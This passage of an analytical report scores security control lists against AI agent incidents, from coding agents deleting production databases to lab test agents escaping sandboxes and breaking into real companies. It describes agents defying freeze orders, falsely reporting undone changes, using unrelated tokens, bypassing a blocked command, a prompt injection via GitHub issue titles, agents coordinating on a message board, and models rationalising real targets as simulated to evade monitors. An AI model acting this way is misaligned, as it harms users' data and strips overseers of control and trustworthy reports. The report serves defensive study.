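The authors also have a commercial interest, since they disclose that their employer, Anaconda, sells security products for agents. Enkrypt AI, which hosts the Registry and has joined Anaconda, sells guardrails and attack testing. Companies that sell these products benefit if agent failures look numerous, and the authors made many judgement calls, including on 113 records in which the agent's causal role is debatable. They planned a correction process independent of their employer, but it was not running when they closed the data.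 Readers can at least check individual records, since each one links to its source.

### Why the autonomy figures mislead

The Registry's figures on autonomy look like evidence for human approval. Among the 336 records in which a generative system acted, 54% of those about fully autonomous agents involved realised harm, compared with 8% for copilots that need approval. A reader might conclude that an approval step prevents most of the harm. Splitting the records by how they became public removes most of the difference:

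| Autonomy shown in the event | Realised harm, all records | In-the-wild events and no-attacker failures | Disclosures and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Copilot that needs approval | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

At every level of autonomy, most in-the-wild events and no-attacker failures involve realised harm, while almost no disclosures or demonstrations do. Disclosures and demonstrations make up 92% of the records on copilots that need approval but only 44% of those on fully autonomous agents. When Kumar and colleagues gave each level the same mix, using the full catalogue, the shares of records with realised harm were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, in the order of the table. They don't treat these figures as reliable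 either, because the approval group has so few records other than disclosures and demonstrations.

The labels also make approval harder to study. Kumar and colleagues assign the level of autonomy from what the agent did in the event, regardless of what the product's marketing promised. They class the Replit agent as semi-autonomous because it ran several commands without approval for each one. If a product was supposed to ask for approval and didn't, its record would presumably be labelled semi-autonomous too, so the approval group would be missing the cases in which approval failed.

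### Coding-agent failures on GitHub

Programmers who use coding agents often report problems as public "issues" on GitHub, a site for sharing code. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) collected 16,586 issues from 13 projects. A vote among three language models identified 789 as safety failures, and three people then read these and confirmed 547. The study concerns harm during ordinary use, so it includes almost nothing about attackers.

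The most common failure was breaking an explicit instruction from the user, which happened in 221 issues. In 134, the agent destroyed data, code or files without authorisation, and in 100 it got around an access restriction. One issue can count under several headings. Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 issues as high or critical severity.

These issues contain more evidence about instructions as a safeguard than the Registry does, because users know what they told the agent. One user wrote "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code". The agent changed a configuration file anyway, the system failed to start, and the agent then falsely claimed to have undone the change. The prevention verdict for the 221 cases would be that an instruction was in place and failed. These failures are a good reason not to accept an instruction in place of approval or least privilege, though nobody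 knows how many other instructions agents obeyed.

The 100 cases of bypassed restrictions are harder to score. In one of them, an agent used file paths that led outside its permitted folder to edit code in another project. This would have failed if the operating system had denied the agent's account access to that project. An assessor would need to know how the tool enforced the limit before deciding whether least privilege failed or was never really in place. Public issues rarely include records of the agent's actions detailed enough to settle this.

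Al Hasan and Biswas recommend limited permissions, rollback points and human approval for sensitive operations, which all resemble items on the existing lists. They also recommend making agents check the current state of files before a major change, and requiring evidence, such as a record of the commands, when an agent reports that it has finished. They based these recommendations on how often each kind of failure appears and did not test whether any of them works. The 134 destructive operations are a reason to try checking files before major changes, but they don't show how many deletions this would prevent.

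The frequencies come from users' complaints, mostly about a few popular tools such as Claude Code, and Al Hasan and Biswas say they cannot estimate how often a given task fails. The frequencies may also go out of date quickly. Reports of agents losing track of earlier constraints or the state of a project fell from 22 in September 2025 to 5 in January 2026, possibly because newer models could take in more text. A control list ranked by the September figures would have given that failure too much weight by January.

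### Monitoring in 480 incidents

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) comes closest to testing written requirements against a general incident database. It compares 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2020 to 2026, with nine provisions of the EU's AI Act, NIST's general risk framework and the EU's data-protection law. The incidents involve AI systems of many kinds, not only agents, but exclude scams and other malicious misuse. The researchers searched the reports and the database's own fields automatically for signs that each provision had been followed, such as words related to monitoring or recalls.

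Mumtaz and colleagues found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires after a system's release in 77.1% of the incidents, and counted these as non-compliant. But a newspaper can describe a harmful decision without knowing whether the company was monitoring the system. The EU also adopted the Act only in 2024, after some of the incidents had happened. For the data-protection law, they instead classed 92.2% of the 219 relevant incidents as having insufficient evidence. That label is more defensible when reports lack the relevant information, and it would suit most of the 77.1% as well.

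Mumtaz and colleagues found that organisations' own monitoring caught only 24 of the 480 incidents. The organisation had complied at least partly with the Act's monitoring rule in 87.5% of these, compared with 5.3% of the 456 that outsiders discovered. They see this as a sign that monitoring may improve compliance, but warn that organisations with good monitoring may be better run in general.

The comparison has a more basic problem. Mumtaz and colleagues used the method of detection as one of their two inputs for scoring compliance with the monitoring rule, so an incident that internal monitoring caught was likely to count as compliant almost by definition. The gap is therefore weak evidence of whether monitoring prevents or reduces harm.

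The low number of internal detections also reflects which incidents become public. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study by Yan and colleagues (2025) of incidents in generative-AI cloud services, in which people reported 38.3% and automated monitors caught the rest. In the AI Incident Database, monitors caught only 5%. The two sets contain different kinds of event, but a fault that a company's monitor catches early is also much less likely to make the news.

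Some controls are easier for outsiders to see than others. Mumtaz and colleagues found a recall, suspension or other withdrawal in 57.5% of incidents, but continuous monitoring in only 9.4%. Customers and journalists notice when a product disappears, while monitoring happens inside the company. The withdrawals show that organisations could stop many of these systems, usually after the harm, but not whether they could have stopped them earlier.

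### Using a database to check a control list

A database is most useful for checking what a list covers. Kumar and colleagues demonstrate this on InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents. Every case involves a prompt injection, and the cases correspond to only three of the Registry's twelve types of system, such as browser agents and coding agents. InjecAgent therefore does not test for failures that involve no attacker, of which the Registry records 92.

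An assessor can check a control list in the same way, by looking for an item that would interrupt each type of failure in the records. In one of the GitHub issues, a developer asked an agent to set up cloud services for a small development dataset. The agent chose an expensive database and created unneeded services. The developer noticed six months later, when the bill had reached $2,400 instead of roughly $30. None of the ten common items mentions a spending limit. Approval before high-impact actions would apply only if someone had classed a $375 monthly charge as high-impact, and least privilege would apply only if the company treated the power to spend money as a form of access.

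That one case is reason enough to ask whether a list should mention spending, but it does not show that a spending limit would have worked. That would depend on where the company set the limit, whether the cloud provider enforced it, and whether the agent could raise it.

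## Case reports from deployed agents

Detailed accounts of single incidents often include facts that the databases lack, such as which credentials the agent held, which safeguards were on and how the victim recovered. Five incidents from 2025 and 2026 have such accounts. In four of them, the agent deleted data without being attacked, despite instructions meant to prevent that. The fifth began with a prompt injection. Tighter limits on the agent's access would probably have prevented all five, although hindsight makes that conclusion too easy to reach.

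### Replit and SaaStr's database

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who build software companies. In July 2025 he was making an app for it on Replit by describing what he wanted to the agent. On the ninth day, after he had declared a code freeze, he found that the live database had lost its records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes his standing instruction as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". In a video cited in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he said he had repeated the order eleven times in capital letters.

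The agent could reach the live data because the development and customer versions of the app used the same database. Lemkin had not known this, according to SaaStr's own account. It is less clear what the agent did. In output reproduced in 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*, the agent attributed the loss to a command it had run without permission, which makes a database's structure match the code. It said it had "panicked" on seeing an empty database. This doesn't explain why the database already looked empty, and a model's explanation of its own behaviour is not a record of what it did. Wang and colleagues, who rebuilt the case, instead blame tests that ran on the live database. In both versions, the loss depended on the shared database.

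Lemkin recovered the data with Replit's rollback feature, even though the agent had told him that this was impossible. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already said that rollback covered database changes. SaaStr writes that the agent had no access to that documentation. Nolan (2025) reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* that Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve rollback, and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

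The ten common items score as follows, with the deletion itself as the harm.

| Item | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Would have prevented it | During a freeze the agent needed no power to change live data, and its command would have failed without it |
| Approval before high-impact actions | Would have prevented it | No software held the command for consent, and Lemkin had forbidden all changes, so he would very probably have refused |
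| Separated environments | Would have prevented it | The same command would have damaged only a development copy |
| Distrust of outside content | Irrelevant | Nobody had planted instructions for the agent to read |
| Vetted components | Irrelevant | No account involves a tampered or faulty component |
| Agent identity and inventory | Irrelevant | Lemkin knew which agent was at work, and listing it in a registry would not have changed its access |
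| Testing before release | Cannot be judged | The public accounts do not describe how Replit tested the agent on apps with live data |
| Logging | Would only have detected it | A log would have shown the command and its time, which Lemkin had to find out by questioning the agent |
| Monitoring with a way to stop the agent | Would only have detected it | A command like this usually finishes before a person can react |
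| Backup and rollback | Would have reduced the harm | Rollback was available and restored the data |

Two of the three "would have prevented it" verdicts depend on the freeze. On an ordinary day the agent's task was to build the app, which meant changing database tables. There was only one database, so even the least access this task required would have let the agent wipe customer records. Least privilege could protect the live data on such days only once Replit had provided a second database. Approval would also have been weaker, because Lemkin was working without a developer and a request to run a short, routine-looking command might not have alarmed him.

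A backup reduces harm only if someone knows it exists and tries it. The verdict on backup describes a control that was already in place and worked, but it was almost useless because Lemkin at first believed the agent. He told Nolan that he would now challenge such a statement.

### What the code freeze was

The table omits the code freeze because nothing enforced it. The agent had been told to observe the freeze, but it was still able to break it, and did. Lemkin wrote on 20 July that there was "no way to enforce a code freeze" in such apps. The agent broke the freeze again seconds later, according to The Register.

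The choice between these two descriptions changes what a control list's authors would learn from the incident. If an assessor writes "approval: in place and failed", the case becomes evidence that approval doesn't work, and the authors might drop the item or look for a replacement. If the assessor writes that enforced approval was absent, the case becomes a reason to install it. An assessor can tell a stated rule from an enforced limit by asking what would happen if the model disregarded the rule. At SaaStr, the command still ran, so the rule was stated but not enforced.

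On Replit today, a similar command would fail. According to Replit's documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and can read its data only through a read-only copy. Changes the agent makes to the structure of the development database still reach the live one when the user publishes the app, but Replit flags any that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. These protections apply to databases Replit manages, so a customer who connects an outside database and stores its password in the project presumably doesn't get them.

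Replit's changes also left Lemkin's original request for a code freeze unmet. The planning mode lets a user talk to the agent without risk, but SaaStr notes that it does not seem to truly enforce a freeze. An assessor should therefore credit Replit with enforcing a limit on live data, but not a code freeze.

### Two databases that took their backups with them

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free data engineering courses on a platform hosted on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. On 26 February 2026 he was using a coding agent, Claude Code, to move a second website to AWS. He managed his systems with Terraform, a program that builds cloud systems from a written description and records what it has built in a state file. Grigorev writes in his postmortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, that the agent advised him to give the new site its own setup. He overruled it to save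 perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

The state file was still on Grigorev's old computer. Terraform therefore had no record of the existing systems, and the agent began to create duplicates of them. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the run and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. He then copied the old Terraform folder across. The agent unpacked it, which replaced the current state file with one that listed the live systems. It then ran "terraform destroy", which removes everything listed in the state file. The command deleted the platform's database, network and servers, along with two and a half years of students' work.

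Grigorev describes his own role slightly differently in two accounts. In the postmortem, he writes that the command seemed logical and that he did not stop it. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says he agreed to it and adds that he had been running the agent with its permission checks off.

Grigorev expected to restore the previous night's backup, but AWS had deleted the automatic backups together with the database. He paid for a higher level of AWS support, and the staff found a copy he could not see. AWS restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He now keeps backups that neither Terraform nor the database controls. Every night, a script restores the latest automatic backup to a new database and runs a query to check that it works. He also turned on deletion protection, moved the state file to shared storage, and began reviewing every plan and running every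 command himself. The new site has its own Terraform project, but he kept both projects in one AWS account because a second would be too much work for one person.

PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms, lost its database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database. The company's founder, Crane, gives the most detailed account from the victim in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing changes. When a credential did not match, the agent searched for another and found a token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but Railway, its hosting company, also accepted it for deleting storage. The agent used it to delete the volume that held the live database.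 The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups.

Crane restored a three-month-old copy, and customers spent the next day rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails. He published his account about 30 hours after the deletion, before Railway could tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data. Railway later recovered all the data, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by its employee Abdelwahab. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery.

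Crane writes that every Railway token had full power over everything. Abdelwahab replies for Railway that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, and that PocketOS's token covered the whole account. He concedes that the steps for creating a token made the broadest kind the easiest to get. But the limits he describes restrict where a token works, and Crane wanted limits on what it can do. So even the narrowest token for managing the live site's domains might have been able to delete the site's data.

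They also disagree about backups. Crane complains that Railway stored them in the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab writes that Railway also keeps offsite copies for disasters, and that the deletion made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the older API that the agent used did not. Railway later added a delay to that API for both volumes and backups.

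### An inbox and a lost instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an OpenClaw agent to check her inbox. She told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to", according to a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. The agent ran on her own small computer and could search her mail and move it to the trash. Fortune (2026) reported that the arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

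Her real inbox was much larger. When a conversation grows too long for a model to process, the software replaces earlier parts with a summary, a step called compaction. Yue believes the summary left out her instruction. The agent began to clear out old mail, and between 6:00 and 6:03 she told it from her phone to stop. It continued until she ran to the computer and stopped it there. TechBriefly (2026) reported that the agent deleted more than 200 emails.

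The cause is not certain. Yue had earlier removed instructions that told the agent to be proactive, and she told another user that she might have missed one, according to *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* (Windows Central). There are no public logs and no postmortem from OpenClaw's developers, according to *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* (CoClaw). OpenClaw's documentation describes plain-language stop commands, so it is also unclear why Yue's had no effect.

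The only change on record is an edit the agent made to its own long-term memory file, which 3DTested reported. The file's contents survive compaction, so a rule there is harder to lose. But it is still only an instruction, and an agent that can edit the file can presumably remove it.

### A tampered release from Cline

Cline is an open-source coding tool. In *Clinejection*, Khan, who found and disclosed the weakness, reports that on 21 December 2025 Cline's maintainers added an agent with broad privileges to sort the issues that users file on GitHub. Willison (2026) later explained that the agent started whenever anyone opened an issue, and that it could run commands and read and write files. The issue's title went straight into the agent's prompt, so a stranger could give the agent instructions by writing them in the title.

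Khan published his findings on 9 February 2026 after Cline ignored his emails. Cline's maintainers fixed the weakness about 30 minutes later and deleted the agent's workflows, according to the timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*. On 17 February, someone used a stolen publishing token to release a tampered version of Cline's command-line program, according to GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026). The attacker reportedly got publishing credentials by using a prompt injection and then a file store shared by Cline's automated jobs, according to the AI Incident Database. Since the agent was already gone by 17 February, the theft presumably happened before 9 February, and the stolen token still worked after the agent was removed.

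The tampered version installed OpenClaw on users' computers without asking. People downloaded it about 4,000 times in eight hours, according to a count by the security firm StepSecurity reported in Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. The damage could have been much worse, but OpenClaw is not malicious in itself, Cline's program was otherwise unchanged, and Cline found no evidence that the attacker had exposed user data. Cline's maintainers released a corrected version, revoked the token and changed how they publish. According to Miggo's copy of the advisory, GitHub's automated system now proves its identity for each release, so a stolen long-lived token should no longer be enough to publish one.

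### The other four incidents against the ten items

In this table, "prevented", "reduced" and "detected" describe what the control did, or would have done had it been in place. "Failed" means the control was in place but did not work, and "unclear" means the public record has too little information to judge. The harm is the deletion in the first three columns and the unwanted installations in the last.

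| Item | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS | OpenClaw | Cline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
| Approval before high-impact actions | Failed | Prevented | Prevented | Unclear |
| Separated environments | Prevented | Failed | Irrelevant | Prevented |
| Distrust of outside content | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Unclear |
| Vetted components | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Reduced |
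| Agent identity and inventory | Irrelevant | Unclear | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Testing before release | Unclear | Unclear | Failed | Unclear |
| Logging | Detected | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Monitoring with a way to stop the agent | Failed | Detected | Reduced | Reduced |
| Backup and rollback | Failed | Failed | Unclear | Reduced |

The approval cell for DataTalks.Club is the most debatable. According to the interview, a person consented to the destructive command, so approval was in place and failed. But Grigorev thought that Terraform was tracking only the duplicates. Terraform normally lists what it is about to destroy and waits for a "yes", but his timeline shows that the command ran with automatic approval. Earlier that evening, he had stopped the agent when he saw a list of resources that was far too long. He might well have stopped it again if he had seen his own database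 on a list of things to delete. A revised version of the item should specify what the approver must see.

It is unclear whether anyone at Cline would have classed the agent's commands as high-impact. The maintainers wanted it to sort issues without supervision, so they might have required approval only for releases. The attacker published the release outside the agent, using a stolen token, so an approval step inside the agent would not have applied.

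Separation failed at PocketOS because the agent's token worked in both staging and production. The agent was working in staging, and it later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. At Cline, the agent that read strangers' text shared a file store with more trusted jobs, so separating them would have cut the reported route to the credentials. The separation item is irrelevant to Yue's case because the agent had to read her real mail to sort it.

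Giving each agent its own identity might have helped at PocketOS. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's interface handled the agent's request exactly like one from an ordinary deployment script. The interface could have applied stricter rules if it had recognised the caller as an agent. But the agent was using a token created for another purpose, and a registry of agents would not necessarily have revealed that.

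The Cline incident is the only one of the five in which distrust of outside content could have helped. A filter might have caught the instructions in the title, or it might have missed them. Preventing an agent that reads text from strangers from running commands or writing files would have been safer, but that control falls under least privilege. Vetting components would have protected Cline's users rather than Cline itself. Users who waited a day before installing new versions would have avoided the tampered one.

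Yue spent weeks on a test inbox that was too small to trigger compaction, so her testing never produced the condition she blames for the failure. Much less is known about testing in the other cases. Railway's chief executive replied to Crane, "We have evals for this", meaning tests, but he did not explain what they covered.

The verdicts on monitoring depend mostly on speed. Nobody could have intervened in the nine seconds at PocketOS. Yue had a few minutes. Her messages from the phone did nothing, but she saved part of her inbox by reaching the computer. The tampered Cline release was available for eight hours, so a faster alarm would have reduced installations. At DataTalks.Club, Grigorev was watching and could have stopped the agent, but the command looked right to him.

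### Four ways for a stated rule to fail

All four incidents without an attacker involved a stated rule, and each rule failed differently. At SaaStr, the agent broke a clear and often repeated order. At PocketOS, the safety rule that the agent later quoted to Crane prohibited destructive *git* commands, which change a project's stored code, but did not mention deleting storage. Yue's instruction may no longer have been in the text the model received when it began to delete. Grigorev recalled in the interview that he had told the agent not to touch the live systems. Because of the swapped state file, a command that seemed to comply with this order destroyed them.

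Better instructions would have helped in only some of these cases. A broader rule might have restrained the agent at PocketOS, and storing Yue's instruction outside the conversation might have preserved it. But no wording would have corrected the state file at DataTalks.Club, and Lemkin's rule was already plain. An enforced limit on deletion could have prevented all four losses, because it works whatever instructions or information the model has. Crane likewise called system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, "advisory, not enforcing", and wants the limits built into tokens and programming interfaces.

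*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) similarly distinguishes advisory reviews from effective gates. An advisory review can record a rejection while the action remains possible, whereas an effective gate applies the decision at the point where software carries out the action.

Enforced limits vary in strength too. Grigorev retold a story from social media in which a user had blocked one deletion command, and the agent wrote and ran a short program that did the same thing. The block covered only one way of deleting files and left the agent's access to them intact. Grigorev also notes that anyone with the right permissions can switch off deletion protection with a command, so it prevents accidents but would not necessarily stop an agent that was trying to delete something. When assessors credit a list with an enforced limit, they should check whether the agent could remove the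 limit or go around it with the access it already has.

### Which items recur

Least privilege is the only item that would probably have prevented all five incidents, but some of these verdicts rely more on hindsight than others. The verdicts are strongest for OpenClaw and Cline. An agent that only suggests deletions does not need the power to delete, and one that sorts issues does not need a command line. Yue and Cline's maintainers could have seen this in advance. At PocketOS, nobody knew what the token could do. They would not have learned this from an item that calls for "minimum" access, though a rule against leaving tokens where an agent can read them might have helped.

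Approval and separation would each have prevented three of the five failures, but these successes overlap. At SaaStr, any one of the three controls would have been enough, so adding up the successes overstates how much protection a company gains from installing all three.

In every case, logging could only detect the failure, not prevent it. Logs would still have been useful, because without them victims had to rely on the agents' own explanations, and the Replit agent's statement about rollback was false. Three controls (distrust of outside content, vetted components and agent identity) were each irrelevant to four incidents. The record has the most gaps on testing. In four incidents, nobody outside the companies can tell what a better test would have found.

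Backups helped only when the agent's command could not also delete them. SaaStr recovered through rollback. Grigorev and Crane each lost their recent backups to the same command that deleted their data, and recovered from copies they had not known about. These two cases are good evidence for adding an item on keeping backups out of an agent's reach, which the joint guidance lacks.

The victims could not always install the decisive control themselves. Replit at the time gave Lemkin no way to enforce a freeze or separate the databases, and Crane may not have been able to get a Railway token that could manage domains but not delete storage. Replit and Railway could change this for every customer at once, and largely did. Grigorev, Yue and Cline's maintainers could have restricted their own agents. A control list written only for organisations that use agents would therefore have reached the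 right people in the last three cases but not in the first two.

### Limits of five chosen cases

These five cases cannot show how often any control works. They were chosen because someone involved had published a detailed account, and people who run small companies or write about technology are more likely to do that than banks or hospitals are. Four of the five are deletions without an attacker. If those four had been prompt injections, distrust of outside content would have been relevant to most of the cases. In none of the five did an agent pay the wrong person or leak private data.

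The sources have their own interests. Crane had contacted lawyers when he wrote his account, Abdelwahab works for the company that Crane blames, and everything known about Yue's case comes from her posts. Incidents inside AI laboratories can have fuller logs, but the laboratories decide what to publish.

The comparison between items is also uneven, because a control that is always missing will look better in a record like this than one that people use. None of the five agents was limited to the access its task required, so these cases can't show how least privilege might fail. Backups, testing and monitoring were in place in several cases, which showed exactly how they fell short.

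## Case reports from AI laboratories' own tests

In 2026, several AI companies found that agents they were testing for hacking skill had broken into real organisations. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents. OpenAI disclosed one in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were not supposed to be able to reach the internet, and both companies believed they couldn't.

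### Anthropic's four incidents

Before releasing its Claude models, Anthropic tests how well they can hack. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to find a piece of secret text, the flag. An outside firm, Irregular, built the exercises that went wrong. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Neither firm knew it was open, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

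In September, Anthropic published a longer analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It covers seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

| Model | What the agent did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and took credentials and customer data | The model recognised that the company was real and carried on |
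| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software; 15 systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the agent used to enter a security firm's database | PyPI's own security systems removed the package in under an hour |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The model concluded that the target was real and stopped |
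| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet analysed this run in depth |

The research model may have stopped by chance. When Anthropic reran it from the same point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time.

Anthropic started looking for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. It found three incidents within a day of starting its review. Two of the victims had noticed nothing, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. Anthropic missed a fourth incident, from January, in its first search. Staff found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as severe.

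Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models kept writing that the real internet was a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and that it should not have relied on their stated beliefs. It still holds that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

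### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what happened when the company ran ExploitGym, a test in which agents have to find and exploit flaws in software. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages and had its own internet connection. They got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in that service. They also used it to leave messages for one another, although they were supposed to be working separately.

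OpenAI's technical report, released the same day, shows that staff had several chances to stop this before the attack on Hugging Face.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet | The significance did not reach the leaders of incident response |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board and a way into the network | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
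| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the package service | OpenAI took it offline and made repairs, and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents the next day |

The agents were back on the internet by 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

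Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 had joined the attack (Greenblatt, 2026). Many were stuck on tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August 2026, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

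### The ten items

In this table, the harm is entry into an outsider's systems. The verdicts use the same short forms as in the table for DataTalks.Club, PocketOS, OpenClaw and Cline.

| Item | Anthropic's incidents | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Prevented: the exercises needed no internet access | Unclear: OpenAI withdrew a shared credential in early July, and agents rebuilt the message board without it |
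| Approval before high-impact actions | Unclear: almost every step of a hacking exercise looks high-impact | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Separated environments | Prevented: the connection was open by mistake | Failed: the agents got out through a shared service |
| Distrust of outside content | Irrelevant | Reduced: some agents acted on other agents' messages |
| Vetted components | Prevented, if the vetting had covered Irregular's network settings | Unclear: nobody knew of the flaws in the package service |
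| Agent identity and inventory | Irrelevant | Unclear: many runs shared a credential, but responders still traced the activity to ExploitGym |
| Testing before release | Failed: earlier tests gave no warning of such behaviour | Failed: OpenAI had tested the sandbox |
| Logging | Detected, in one case about seven months later | Detected |
| Monitoring with a way to stop the agent | Prevented, according to Anthropic's replays | Failed: alerts came, but staff let the run continue |
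| Backup and rollback | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |

Anthropic's column has "prevented" verdicts for least privilege, separation and vetting, but all three describe closing the same connection, so they should count only once.

The verdict on distrust of outside content is unusual because the messages came from other agents, not from an attacker. One of OpenAI's agents wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as authorisation. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part. More agents might have refused under a rule that only a verified user can authorise an action, but the rule would not have closed the route to the internet.

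The evidence is strongest for monitoring, because both companies replayed their logs through monitors that had not been running at the time. Anthropic tested several monitors on the three incidents it analysed in depth. The filters that stop customers from using Claude for cyberattacks would have blocked all three. But the exercise's own instructions triggered them, so they would also have blocked the test, which is why Anthropic doesn't use them in such tests.

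A second monitor checks each action of Anthropic's coding agent before the action runs. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. A third monitor reviews transcripts afterwards. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. When Anthropic gave the monitor only the prompts, actions and results, without the reasoning, the rate rose to about 50%. Either version would satisfy a control list that requires only "monitoring".

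Anthropic's newest monitors, which block an action before it runs, reliably caught the behaviour. But Anthropic built them after the July incidents, when it already knew what they had to catch. Their success is therefore weaker evidence than the same result from a monitor designed before the incidents.

OpenAI similarly claims that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It probably would have, but an alert on 27 June had already led responders to the message board, and they let the run continue. An earlier warning would have prevented the attack only if someone had acted on it.

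### Controls that people believed were in place

The verdict on "separated environments" differs for each company. In Anthropic's incidents the barrier did not exist, which in GAO's terms was a deficiency in implementation. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on this one layer of defence. Checking every route to the internet before the exercises began would very probably have revealed the open connection, and Anthropic lists such a check among the measures that could have helped.

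OpenAI had "tested and validated" its barrier, but the test was not good enough for the agents that later ran inside. More seriously, after learning on 5 July that agents had taken over the package service, OpenAI repaired the flaws it knew about and restarted the tests two days later. By then it had strong evidence that these agents could find flaws its staff could not. A reasonable condition for restarting would have been a fresh attempt to break out, using a model at least as capable as those being tested.

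An audit would probably have missed both problems. If an auditor had asked Anthropic in June whether its test agents were isolated, everyone involved would have said yes, and the prompts would have supported that answer. OpenAI could even have produced a test result. So when an organisation reports that a control was in place, an assessor should ask who last checked it, when, and how. Without those answers, a control recorded as "was in place and failed" may never have been there, and the people who maintain the list may weaken or drop an item that would have worked.

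Anthropic's prompts made the problem worse by telling the models "you have no internet access" as a fact, which gave a model that reached a real website some reason to think the site was fake. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if the configuration is wrong. In reruns, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often after Anthropic added clues that it had no authorisation. Mythos 5 mostly kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. Clearer wording therefore helps, but it could not replace the missing barrier.

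### Whether deployers' lists apply to a test environment

Singapore's framework is for organisations that deploy agents, and a company testing an unreleased model has arguably not deployed anything. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners fits these cases better because it has a part for developers and advises them to test agents in a sandbox. Both companies thought they were doing this. The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA fit best, since they are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents.

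The joint guidance appeared in May 2026, after Anthropic's January incident and the earliest of the other three incidents, which occurred in April. The October practices responded to that summer's incidents, so an assessor should not credit them with predicting the failures.

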